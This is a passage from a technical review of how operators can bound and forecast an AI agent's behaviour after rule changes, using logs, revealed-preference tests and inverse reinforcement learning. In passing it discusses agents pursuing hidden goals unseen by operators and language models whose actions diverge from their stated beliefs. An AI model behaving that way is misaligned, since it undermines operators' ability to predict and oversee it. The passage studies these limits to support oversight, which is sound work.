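$$\Delta_{1>0}\ge 1-\frac{2-0.4-0.2}{0.9}\approx-0.56,$$

where 0.4 is the share of all patients who have $Z=1$ and do well on treatment 1, and 0.2 is the share who have $Z=1$ and do badly on treatment 0. The bound for treatment 0 is still −1. If 100% of the new patients had $Z=1$, the two bounds would be −0.4 and −0.8, as with the second drug. Bellot and colleagues note that these bounds are not sharp in general, so an agent may be more predictable than they indicate.

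### Relaxing the assumptions

The analysis so far assumes that the agent's beliefs match the logs exactly, that it always takes the option it expects to be best, and that it pursues the reward the operator observes. Bellot and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. The table shows the effect on the medical example when the second drug fixes $Z$ at 1.

| Assumption | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
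|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match the logs, reward observed | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs within 0.1 of the logs | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Hidden goal that agrees with 90% of observed successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Hidden goal with no known agreement | −1 | −1 |

**Approximate grounding** lets the agent's beliefs differ from the observed probabilities by up to $\delta$, measured here by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Bellot and colleagues estimated the bounds for $\delta=0.1$ by drawing random distributions near the observed one and keeping those within the limit. Random draws rarely hit the extreme case, so their figures are slightly too optimistic. The exact minimum is −0.6 for treatment 1 and −0.9 for treatment 0. The minimum for treatment 1 occurs when the agent believes that the share of patients who have $Z=1$ and do well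 on treatment 1 is 0.3 instead of 0.4, and that the share who have $Z=1$ and do badly on treatment 0 is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

In the short-queue example, an error of $\delta$ can likewise lower the gap of 0.12 by $2\delta$. The conclusion that the agent will avoid review therefore has a breakdown point of 0.06, and an agent whose beliefs about closing rates are only roughly right could easily have a larger error than that.

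An agent that optimises imperfectly reliably avoids a decision only if another one looks better by more than some margin $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ replaces 0 on the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality. In the short-queue example, the operator can rule out review when $\lambda$ is below 0.12, or below $0.12-2\delta$ if the agent's beliefs may also be wrong.

This margin does not work for an agent that follows logit choice. The original ticket agent sent 27% of tickets to a path worth a whole unit less. Since $Y$ cannot exceed 1, a margin large enough to allow for such choices would never rule anything out. The gap of 0.12 implies only that such an agent will use the fast path for at least 53% of tickets.

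**A hidden goal** means that the agent pursues some $Y^*$ that the operator cannot see, in place of the observed $Y$. In the medical example, $Y$ might be a laboratory measure of the disease and $Y^*$ the agent's own notion of health. Bellot and colleagues assume that when $Y$ is 1, $Y^*$ is also 1 with probability at least $\alpha$. The lower bound for treatment 1 becomes

$$\Delta_{1>0}\ge\alpha\,P_1(Z=1,Y=1)-1.$$

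With $\alpha=0.9$ this is $0.36-1=-0.64$, and the corresponding figure for treatment 0 is $0.18-1=-0.82$. With $\alpha=0$ both are $-1$, and the logs do not help.

This bound can never be positive, because neither $\alpha$ nor the probability can exceed 1. An operator who assumes only this much can't rule out any decision, however long the log is. The assumption restricts the hidden goal only in cases where $Y$ is 1, so the agent might value every observed failure of the other treatment as a success. Bellot and colleagues nevertheless present this bound as evidence that bounds can remain informative when the goal is hidden.

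A second assumption, that $Y^*$ is also 0 with probability at least $\alpha$ whenever $Y$ is 0, solves this. The lower bound in the short-queue example is then $1.12\alpha-1$, so the operator can rule out review if $\alpha$ is above about 0.89. A goal that agrees with the observed reward 90% of the time, whether that reward is 0 or 1, would just meet this condition.

**Assumptions about causes** can narrow the bounds. In the medical example, hidden factors affect both blood pressure and outcomes, so patients who already had $Z=1$ may differ from the rest. Among those patients, the success rate is 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. An agent that believed there were no hidden factors would expect the same rates for everyone, so the operator could rule out the agent choosing treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that some observed variable accounts for the connection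 between blood pressure and outcomes. Either assumption has to describe what the agent believes, even if that belief is false. An agent that wrongly believes there are no hidden factors will still choose treatment 1.

### What the logs have to contain

These bounds require more information than the ones for unknown rewards, because the operator has to observe the reward in every case, or at least something with a known relationship to it. For a deployed language model, there may be no such record. For example, a log can show whether a ticket closed the same day, but not whether the agent's reward depends on that.

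The data must also include every decision in every situation the agent might face. This is hard to reconcile with an agent that always takes the best option, because it would stop trying the others. Bellot and colleagues suggest the agent may have tried the other options before settling on one. If the medical agent had given every patient treatment 1, the logs would contain no outcomes for treatment 0, and the lower bounds would be −0.6 and −1.

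*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that untried actions cause a related problem in explaining an agent's mistakes. Even if an analyst knows the agent's world model and how it plans, the logs may not show how much of its loss came from a faulty world model and how much from poor planning, however many episodes they contain. The world model may be exactly right about everything the agent did, so that all the ambiguity comes from actions it never took. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives a formal way to tell when a question about a model depends on more than the logged interactions.

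As with the bounds for unknown rewards, the log must also record everything that influenced the agent's choice. Otherwise the operator may start from the wrong $P_d$, even for a perfectly grounded agent.

The theorems also assume unlimited data and no feedback. They would not cover a ticket agent whose use of review lengthens the queue and so changes its later choices. The medical example has two treatments, a yes-or-no outcome and five invented types of patient. Bellot and colleagues did not test their bounds on the decisions of a trained agent.

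### Recovering the world model itself

Other work looks for conditions under which behaviour reveals an agent's beliefs more precisely. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt with another choice between two treatments. A hidden condition determines which treatment works. An experimenter sets the probability of that condition to $x$, tells the agent, and raises $x$ until the agent switches treatments. At the switch, the agent must expect the same result from both. Suppose treatment 1 works only when the condition is present, treatment 0 works only when it is absent, and the agent switches at $x=0.6$. The agent must then believe that treatment 0 is 1.5 times as effective when the condition is absent as treatment 1 is when it is present, because $0.6\times1=0.4\times1.5$.

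Richens and Everitt prove that enough comparisons of this kind recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the reward. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every intervention, the error in the recovered model grows roughly in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The method needs a known reward and an agent that responds competently to each intervention, so ordinary logs are rarely enough. Levine lists as an open problem the number of experiments needed if each shows a single action instead of the agent's exact policy. Levine also notes that one cannot infer both the goal and the world model from behaviour alone.

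Agents that randomise, like the ticket agent, give weaker evidence of their beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a related theorem to them, but the world model recovered from such an agent is less accurate than one recovered from an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation.

The survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports that a single dataset of an agent's choices can identify the agent's causal diagram, except for differences that do not affect the diagram's predictions. This holds when the reward is known, the choices follow the logit formula, and any two causes of the same variable in the diagram are connected to each other.

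All of these results depend on the agent being competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent performs badly in the real environment, an analyst can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks competent. An agent that keeps using the slow path after the swap might believe that path is still fast, or it might know about the swap and choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about rewards and planners therefore has a counterpart for beliefs.

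### Beliefs inferred from language models

The closest thing to an empirical test is *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which examined whether one number, inferred from some of a language model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about the same case. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players with hidden roles in the game Werewolf, and social science experiments with two possible results. For each of 500 cases per domain, a model answered three prompts about how likely something was and 13 that asked for a decision. Most of the decision prompts stated the stakes, for example that missing the disease was four times as bad as a false alarm.

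For the most capable models, the inferred belief explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers that Smolin and Wilder had held back. Smolin and Wilder also stated equivalent stakes as a probability threshold, as the costs of errors and as a bet. When they fitted their formula to two of these framings, or to two domains, and predicted the third, it still explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt described the decision as a bet.

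Changing the stated stakes is the simplest kind of rule change, a known change to payoffs, so these results are encouraging for forecasts about capable models. However, Smolin and Wilder tested beliefs about facts that stayed the same when the stakes changed, such as whether a patient had the disease, and did not test beliefs about what a new rule would cause. Each decision also stood alone, so no model had to plan ahead.

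A belief inferred from one run may not carry over to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability more than once after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between lines of reasoning. Predictions were usually better, sometimes by a large margin, when the evidence came from the same line of reasoning as the decision.

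An operator could also ask the agent what it believes. Bellot and colleagues left out verbal reports because an agent's statements might not match its actions. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated probabilities with decisions in simplified diagnosis tasks, using a test that does not require knowing the model's reward. The decisions reflected some information that the stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

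Stated beliefs could narrow the ticket agent's interval. If the agent pursues the speed reward and states a 90% probability that the teams have swapped, and its true belief is within 10 percentage points of that, then $q$ lies between 0.8 and 1. The fast path's share after the swap is then between 27% and 35%, whereas the logs alone give 27% to 73%. The operator would still need evidence for the 10-point margin, preferably from questions about earlier rule changes whose effect on the agent's choices is already in the logs.

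## Whether AI agents are consistent enough for the bounds to apply

Every informative forecast from the ticket agent's logs requires assuming that something about the agent stays the same when the rules change, such as its reward function, its mix of preference types or a cap on its regret. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that without such an assumption, the logs would not rule out any response. Economists have a test for part of this assumption, and researchers have applied it to language models since 2023.

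### A test with two purchases

Suppose the operator gives the ticket agent $100 a day to buy working time from the fast team and the review team, and the prices change overnight.

| Day | Fast team, per minute | Review team, per minute | The agent buys | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 20 fast, 40 review | $95 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 35 fast, 30 review | $80 |

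On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's combination and kept $5, so its choice suggests that it prefers Monday's combination. On Tuesday it could have bought Monday's combination and kept $20, which suggests the opposite. If the agent always values extra time, no single utility function explains both purchases. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that arise through a chain of purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains the theorem behind the GARP test, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Under this theorem, a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function accounts for all of them.

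Most real choosers break the rule at least once, so economists also measure how badly they break it. To compute the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), the analyst counts a purchase as preferred to an alternative only if the alternative would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of the money spent. The CCEI is the level $e$ must fall to before the contradictions disappear. In the example, Monday's comparison drops out once $e$ is below 0.95, which removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 0.95. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Afriat also proved that choices pass the relaxed test at $e$ exactly when a utility function can explain them at that level of efficiency. Roughly, the two purchases are consistent if we allow the agent to waste up to 5% of its budget.

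The test can also produce bounds. Hal Varian showed in 1982 that GARP alone gives a range of predictions at new prices, as *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) points out. Suppose the operator has seen only Monday's purchase and knows Tuesday's prices. The agent's $100 could buy anywhere from 0 to 50 fast minutes. But Monday's combination would cost only $80 on Tuesday, so an agent that satisfies GARP must prefer whatever it buys instead, and it could not have afforded that purchase on Monday. The agent must therefore buy fewer than 33⅓ fast minutes. If it may waste 5% of its budget, the limit rises to 35 minutes, and if it may waste 20%, the limit disappears. One minus the CCEI can therefore serve as a sensitivity parameter for an agent that spends a budget.

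### What a score of 1 leaves open

A CCEI of 1 does not reveal the agent's utility function, because many functions can explain the same purchases. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent agent may pursue a terrible objective. The score also does not distinguish optimisation from habit. An agent that always spends half its money on each team, whatever the prices, scores 1 because it behaves as if it were maximising the product of the two amounts.

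The score also depends on how hard the test is. In its ordinary logs, the ticket agent chooses between the same two options on the same terms every time, so it could never fail. At the other extreme, Aguiar and Kashaev analysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. Aguiar and Kashaev cite evidence that the CCEI is highly sensitive to experimental design, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

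The CCEI can also equal 1 even though GARP fails, if an alternative would have cost exactly as much as the actual purchase. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids this. Another solution is to use one of the other measures listed in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026). The money pump index measures how much money a trader could make from the agent's contradictory choices. In the example, the trader buys Monday's combination at Tuesday's prices for $80 and sells it to the agent on Monday for $100. The trader also buys Tuesday's combination at Monday's prices for $95 and sells it to the agent on Tuesday for $100. The profit is $25 on sales of $200, or 12.5%, whereas the CCEI puts the inconsistency of the same two purchases at 5%.

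### Scores for language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's average on the same tasks. The scores barely changed with the age or gender given in the prompt, but did change with the wording of the choice.

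*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of these tasks with four later models. In the risk task, the model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates and was told that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. Each model did 100 runs of 25 rounds. The table gives the average CCEI for three ways of asking.

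| Model | One question at a time | All 25 questions in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |

People's averages in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. The two larger models scored above that range however the questions were asked, while the two small ones scored well below it when they had to answer all the questions at once. Results were similar when the task was sharing money with another person.

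When the questions came one at a time, the model could see its earlier answers, which may have helped it stay consistent. An agent that starts a new session for every ticket can't see its answers from earlier tickets. Each of the 100 runs also got its own score, so a model could score 1 in every run while following a different utility function in each.

Wang and colleagues then assigned the models personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of the personas changed the CCEI significantly. But in a separate set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, personas significantly changed 36% of the average choices tested. A model's preferences may therefore be coherent under every persona but differ from one persona to another, although the two results come from different kinds of task.

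Other evidence on roles conflicts with this. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Wen found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Wang and colleagues' personas also included occupations, so the kind of role does not obviously explain the difference. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each test. This makes the test fairer, but the result then applies only to that role.

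### Preferences that change with order and wording

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that a language model picks its next token, a word or part of a word, by exactly the logit formula, with its internal scores as the values. If a single token expresses the choice, the formula holds by construction. Whether the scores reflect a stable utility function is still an open question.

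Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models answered with one letter, without reasoning first, and each question had its own session. Buchanan and Foster then used six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1, to test whether the choices fitted a utility function.

| Diagnostic | What the model should do | Range of scores |
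|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Completeness | Answer with one of the permitted letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |
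| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly, but the strength of their preferences depended on irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios in both orders. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, order never decided the choice. When higher return came with higher risk, the models picked the same position both times, and so a different portfolio each time, in 14% of pairs. They did so in 42% of pairs when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility.

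This matters for the ticket agent because its two paths are only one unit apart. In Llama 3.1 70B, being listed first added about 0.59 to an option's log odds. If the ticket agent had the same bias and its prompt had always listed the fast path first, listing it second would cut that path's share from 73% to about 45%, with no change in the rules. In the four models that Buchanan and Foster also tested with written reasoning, the bias became larger, and in one of them it reversed direction.

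Rewording also changed the preferences themselves. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk in one number, which is higher for more cautious models. This number varied by a factor of nearly four across the twelve models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when the same options appeared in a more compact layout. That drop is enough to switch the model's preference from a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% to one with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. Gemma 4's value varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across three wordings.

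An operator may be able to set an agent's preferences instead of inferring them. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match two chosen levels of caution, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios not used in training, they estimated levels of 0.000087 and 0.00456. The fine-tuned models also treated identical portfolios almost equally, with reflexivity scores of about 0.99. But the new portfolios came in the same prompt format, so the test doesn't show whether the trained preferences would survive a rewording.

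Wording can even determine how a model responds to a rule change. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast always chose a certified vendor when the prompt said that the regulation required one, with or without a small fine. When the prompt only announced a regulation covering such purchases, compliance was 60% without the fine and 8% with it. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but the 52-point gap is too large to be chance. An operator who had tested the fine only under the first wording would have concluded that it had no effect.

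### When actions depart from beliefs

The previous section's forecast of 27% to 35% for the ticket agent used the agent's stated belief that the two teams had swapped speeds, and assumed that the agent acts on that belief. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this assumption with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in a simple grid game where the model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole map and chose one of four directions.

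To measure the model's beliefs, Okcu and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers) to read its position and the status of the key and door from its internal activity. In separate runs, they asked it directly about facts such as whether the next cell to the left was a wall. They also used IRL to fit a logit model of how much the agent valued each state, based on its moves. The belief–action gap is the value the agent gives up by making its actual move instead of the best one, given the beliefs from the probes and the fitted values. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

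Part of this improvement may come from the measurement. The probes located the agent less precisely after it had reasoned, so more of its lost value counted as uncertainty about the state. The total loss fell by less, from 0.681 to 0.582.

The gap measures lost value, not how often the agent acted against its beliefs. The closest measure of that frequency is the accuracy of the fitted value model. In states kept out of the fitting, the model correctly predicted 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. A gap of 0.268 is also compatible with logit choice, since the ticket agent follows the logit formula exactly and has an average regret of 0.27.

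Other results are harder to reconcile with belief-guided choice. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. In 161 instances it switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of these it still answered all six questions about the current state correctly. In a related experiment, the same kind of value model predicted 96% of an optimal planner's moves but only 45% of the agent's, so poor information about the state does not fully explain the value model's low accuracy on the agent.

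Questioning a model may also bring out information that the model did not use when it acted, as Okcu and colleagues acknowledge. Either explanation weakens an operator's forecast if it is based on stated beliefs. Suppose the ticket agent answers that the teams have swapped but routes up to one ticket in five as if they had not. The forecast then widens from 27% to 35% to a range of 27% to 43%.

### Three kinds of stability

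These tests can check whether a single utility function explains an agent's choices under one prompt, and whether the same function applies under other prompts and in other versions of the model. They can also check whether it still applies after the rules change, which is what matters for a forecast.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A single purchase always satisfies GARP. If an agent made one purchase on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the operator changed its rules in between, each day's log would score 1 on its own, and any contradiction would appear only when the analyst combined them. A high score from before a rule change therefore shows that the old choices were coherent, but forecasting the new ones still requires assuming that the agent's preferences have not changed.

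Read optimistically, the evidence suggests that capable models behave enough like utility maximisers for the bounds to be useful. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost 1 however Wang and colleagues asked. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested recognised a clearly better option, and Smolin and Wilder could predict much of how capable models respond to new stakes. These results give some support to using the bounds when payoffs change modestly and the prompt otherwise stays the same.

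On a pessimistic reading, the "agent" in the logs may be several decision-makers. Suppose the operator used two versions of the system prompt equally often, and the agent sent 95% of tickets down the fast path under one and 51% under the other. The overall fast share is then 73%. If a new rule puts a one-unit penalty on the fast path, an analyst who treats the log as coming from one agent forecasts a fast share of 50%. Applying the penalty to each version separately gives 87% and 28%, an average of 58%. The first forecast is wrong even though both versions follow the logit formula exactly and the analyst knows the size of the penalty.

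The operator can prevent this error by recording the exact prompt and model version for each decision and analysing each combination separately. That doesn't help with a prompt or version that has never been used. Operators often announce a rule change by editing the prompt, and the studies found preferences least stable when the prompt changed, so the pessimistic reading is more convincing for language models.

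### Choosing a measured inconsistency as the tolerance

For an agent that chooses between a few actions, the most useful sensitivity parameter is how much the log odds shift after a change that should not matter, such as reordering the options or rewording the prompt. The operator can compare this shift directly with 0.5, the breakdown point for the conclusion that the ticket agent will use the fast path less than half the time.

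Many of the measured shifts are larger than that. Swapping the order of two options changes their log odds by twice the position bias, because one option loses the advantage and the other gains it. Across the seven open-weight models in Buchanan and Foster, the average shift ranged from 0.3 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.8 in Qwen 3 14B, and it exceeded 0.5 in six of them. On their score for irrelevant alternatives, a shift of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.76, and eight of the twelve models scored lower, which indicates a larger shift.

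It is better for an operator to measure the shift on the deployed agent, using its own prompt and typical tickets, than to borrow these figures. The same difference in value moves Gemma 4's log odds almost forty times as far as Llama 3.1 8B's, so a shift that reverses one model's choice may be trivial for another.

The belief–action gap is a weaker candidate. It could serve as a cap on regret, but its size depends on the probes and the fitted values, and calculating it requires access to the model's internal activity. The CCEI needs only the agent's choices, but it applies to spending decisions and does not translate directly into the ticket agent's log odds.

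Whichever measure the operator picks, a shift above the breakdown point is a good reason to distrust the conclusion, but a shift below that point is a weaker reason to trust it, because a real rule change may affect the agent more than a new layout does.

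## Whether logs are enough or the rules must be varied on purpose

Most of the methods so far assume that the log records everything the agent responded to. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example where it doesn't. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, the patients look alike, and an analyst could conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time, even though no doctor made a mistake.

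The ticket agent might similarly choose the fast path 73% of the time because it sends every calm customer there and every angry one to review, with a strong preference in both cases. A one-unit penalty on the fast path would then leave the share at 73% instead of lowering it to the forecast 50%.

### Limiting the influence of hidden context

Statisticians handle this problem by asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces the approach to a dispute about smoking. In 1958 Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to account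 for the link. A hidden factor that strong seemed unlikely, so the calculation strengthened the evidence that smoking was harmful.

Two later models, by Paul Rosenbaum and Zhiqiang Tan, limit how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of a choice. For the ticket agent, Rosenbaum's model compares two tickets that look the same in the log and assumes that their odds of going down the fast path differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$. Tan's model compares each ticket's true probability $p$ with the logged share:

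$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{p/(1-p)}{0.73/0.27} \le \Lambda.$$

If $\Lambda$ is 1, nothing hidden affects the choice. Two tickets whose odds are each within a factor $\Lambda$ of the logged odds can differ from each other by up to a factor of $\Lambda^2$, so Tan's limit implies Rosenbaum's with $\Gamma=\Lambda^2$. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) proves this. Neither model needs a formula for how the hidden factor works.

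Tan's limit applies to the penalty forecast if the agent follows logit choice on each ticket. With $\Lambda=2$, the chance of the fast path is between 58% and 84% on every ticket. A one-unit penalty lowers these extremes to 33% and 67%. The highest forecast is 53%, which comes from a mixture of tickets at the two extremes that averages 73% before the penalty. The lowest is 50%, which is correct if the tickets are all alike.

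| Largest hidden influence, $\Lambda$ | Fast share after the penalty, same mix of tickets | Fast share if the mix can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% to 53% | 33% to 67% |
| 10 | 50% to 65% | 9% to 91% |
| No limit | 50% to 73% | 0 to 100% |

Hidden context therefore makes the agent look more responsive to the penalty than it is. The conclusion that the share will fall below 60% is fairly safe if the mix of tickets stays the same, because overturning it would take a hidden influence of nearly 5. If the mix can change, an influence of 1.5 is enough to overturn it.

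Critics often call such limits too pessimistic. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that a single unusual kind of case can determine $\Lambda$, and proposes limiting the average influence instead. For example, a legal threat in a customer's message might change the ticket agent's odds a thousandfold, but very few messages contain one.

Operators have one advantage over hospitals in that they can store everything the agent reads. The only hidden context is then whatever the analyst ignores when grouping tickets, and the analyst can go back and look for it.

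### Estimating how much is missing

Benac and colleagues estimate the smallest amount of hidden information that would make the logged choices look optimal. They first fit an ordinary IRL reward to the logs. They then freeze that reward and add separate adjustments for each logged run, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments as small as possible. The average size of the adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

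In a simulated navigation task, a hidden variable determined whether the experts turned left or right at a junction. Ordinary IRL predicted 68% of their moves near the junction, and the adjustments raised this to almost 100%. The adjustments averaged 1.2 in size for this task and 1.1 for one where a single hidden variable controlled two junctions. The average rose to 2.7 when two independent hidden variables controlled the two junctions. In real intensive-care records, the average was 13.7 when the analyst saw only the time of each treatment decision and 5.6 when the analyst saw all the recorded clinical variables. Adding only variables that had little to do with treatment barely changed it from 13.7.

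These figures depend on the assumption that the experts chose almost optimally. An erratic agent would leave similar inconsistencies in the log, and the method would attribute them to missing information. The method therefore does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection.

Hidden context can also make the log misleading about the results of actions. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues describe an expert who sees a coin flip that reveals which of two options gives a reward, and always picks that option. An observer who can't see the coin sees only an even split between the options, and copying that split gets half the expert's reward on average. In general, if the expert took an action in a share $p$ of cases and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Manski's worst-case bounds on that action's average reward are $1-p$ wide. Ruan and colleagues derive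 corresponding bounds for transition probabilities. They also prove that if hidden context affects both rewards and transitions, no policy learned from the logs is guaranteed to do as well as the expert.

This affects forecasts because the methods for agents that plan ahead take the transition probabilities from the log. If the ticket agent sends only easy tickets down the fast path, the log will overstate how quickly that path would close harder ones.

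### Actions missing from the log

For an action the agent never took, $p$ is 0 and the bounds on the action's average reward run from 0 to 1. However long the log is, it contains no data on what that action leads to.

An action's absence from the log is evidence about the agent's preferences only if the action was available. If the ticket agent could have escalated any of 1,000 tickets to an engineer and never did, the chance of escalation is probably below 0.3% per ticket. Under logit choice, escalation is then worth at least 5.5 units less than the fast path, but the gap could be 6 units or 600. A bonus of 3 units for escalating would raise the share of tickets escalated to 6% at most. With a bonus of 6 units, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 55%.

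If the agent was not allowed to escalate, the log does not provide even this one-sided limit. Any value for escalation fits the log, so under a rule that allows escalation, the agent could choose it anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time. To narrow that range, the operator has to either assume something about how escalation resembles the existing paths or let the agent try it.

### Learning from a second environment

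A trial can also resolve the ambiguity about the agent's reward. Suppose the operator swaps the two teams' speeds for a batch of tickets, tells the agent, and sees the fast path's share fall to 38%, which is a log odds of −0.5. The old and new logs then give two equations:

$$[r(\text{fast})-r(\text{review})]+[r(\text{same day})-r(\text{later})]=1,$$

$$[r(\text{fast})-r(\text{review})]-[r(\text{same day})-r(\text{later})]=-0.5.$$

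Adding them shows that using the fast path is worth 0.25 more than using review, so $w$ is ¼. Closing the same day is worth 0.75. The operator can now forecast changes that the trial did not include. If review closed every ticket the same day and the fast path closed half of them, the fast share would be 47%. With only the old logs, $w$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the forecast would range from 38% to 73%.

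With many states, the logs from each environment leave one unknown number per state, the state's value $V$. The reward has to be the same in both environments, so for every state and action

$$\ln\pi_1+V_1-\gamma E_1[V_1']=\ln\pi_2+V_2-\gamma E_2[V_2'],$$

where the subscripts refer to the two environments and $V'$ is the value of the next state. With $X$ states there are $2X$ unknowns. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients on these unknowns has rank $2X-1$. Cao and colleagues had already shown that two sufficiently different environments are enough, but their condition was hard to check. The rank is easy to compute if the analyst knows the transition probabilities.

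Some rewards can't be identified from any number of environments. For example, if the ticket agent's state includes the number of tickets arriving each day, which it can't influence, a reward for busy days would never affect its choices. Predicting behaviour can still be possible when the reward is unidentified. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for whether two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third. In a simulated grid with random wind, no number of environments identified the reward, but four environments with different wind patterns were enough to find the best policy for a new pattern.

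The rank condition can also hold when two environments hardly differ, but a finite log is then of little use. Suppose that instead of a full swap, 1% of fast-path tickets close late and 1% of reviewed tickets close the same day. The fast share would be between 72.7% and 73.1% whatever $w$ is, so it would take about 1.2 million such tickets to measure $w$ as precisely as 100 tickets do after a full swap.

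Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example with two environments where the agent's actions have almost no effect on what happens next. The exact opposite of the agent's true reward then explains its behaviour nearly as well, but leads to very poor decisions in a third environment where actions matter. They therefore replace the rank condition with a measure of how much the environments differ, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that go undetected in each environment. If the angles are large enough, a reward that fits both environments closely will also work in any other. A reward learned from one environment is guaranteed to work only for small changes in transitions.

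These results assume that the agent pursues the same reward in every environment and knows what its actions lead to in each. Wording can change a language model's preferences, as the consistency tests showed, so an operator should at least keep the prompt format the same across environments.

### Choosing which environments to observe

If trials are expensive, the operator can choose them using a two-phase algorithm proposed by Villin and colleagues. The algorithm first observes the agent in each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in the available environments.

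After the first phase, the loss from using the estimated reward provably falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observed runs. The rate does not depend on how many environments are available, although having more lengthens the first phase. The guarantee also extends to environments outside the available set. If those environments depend on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals, however, the guarantee includes an error that more data can't remove.

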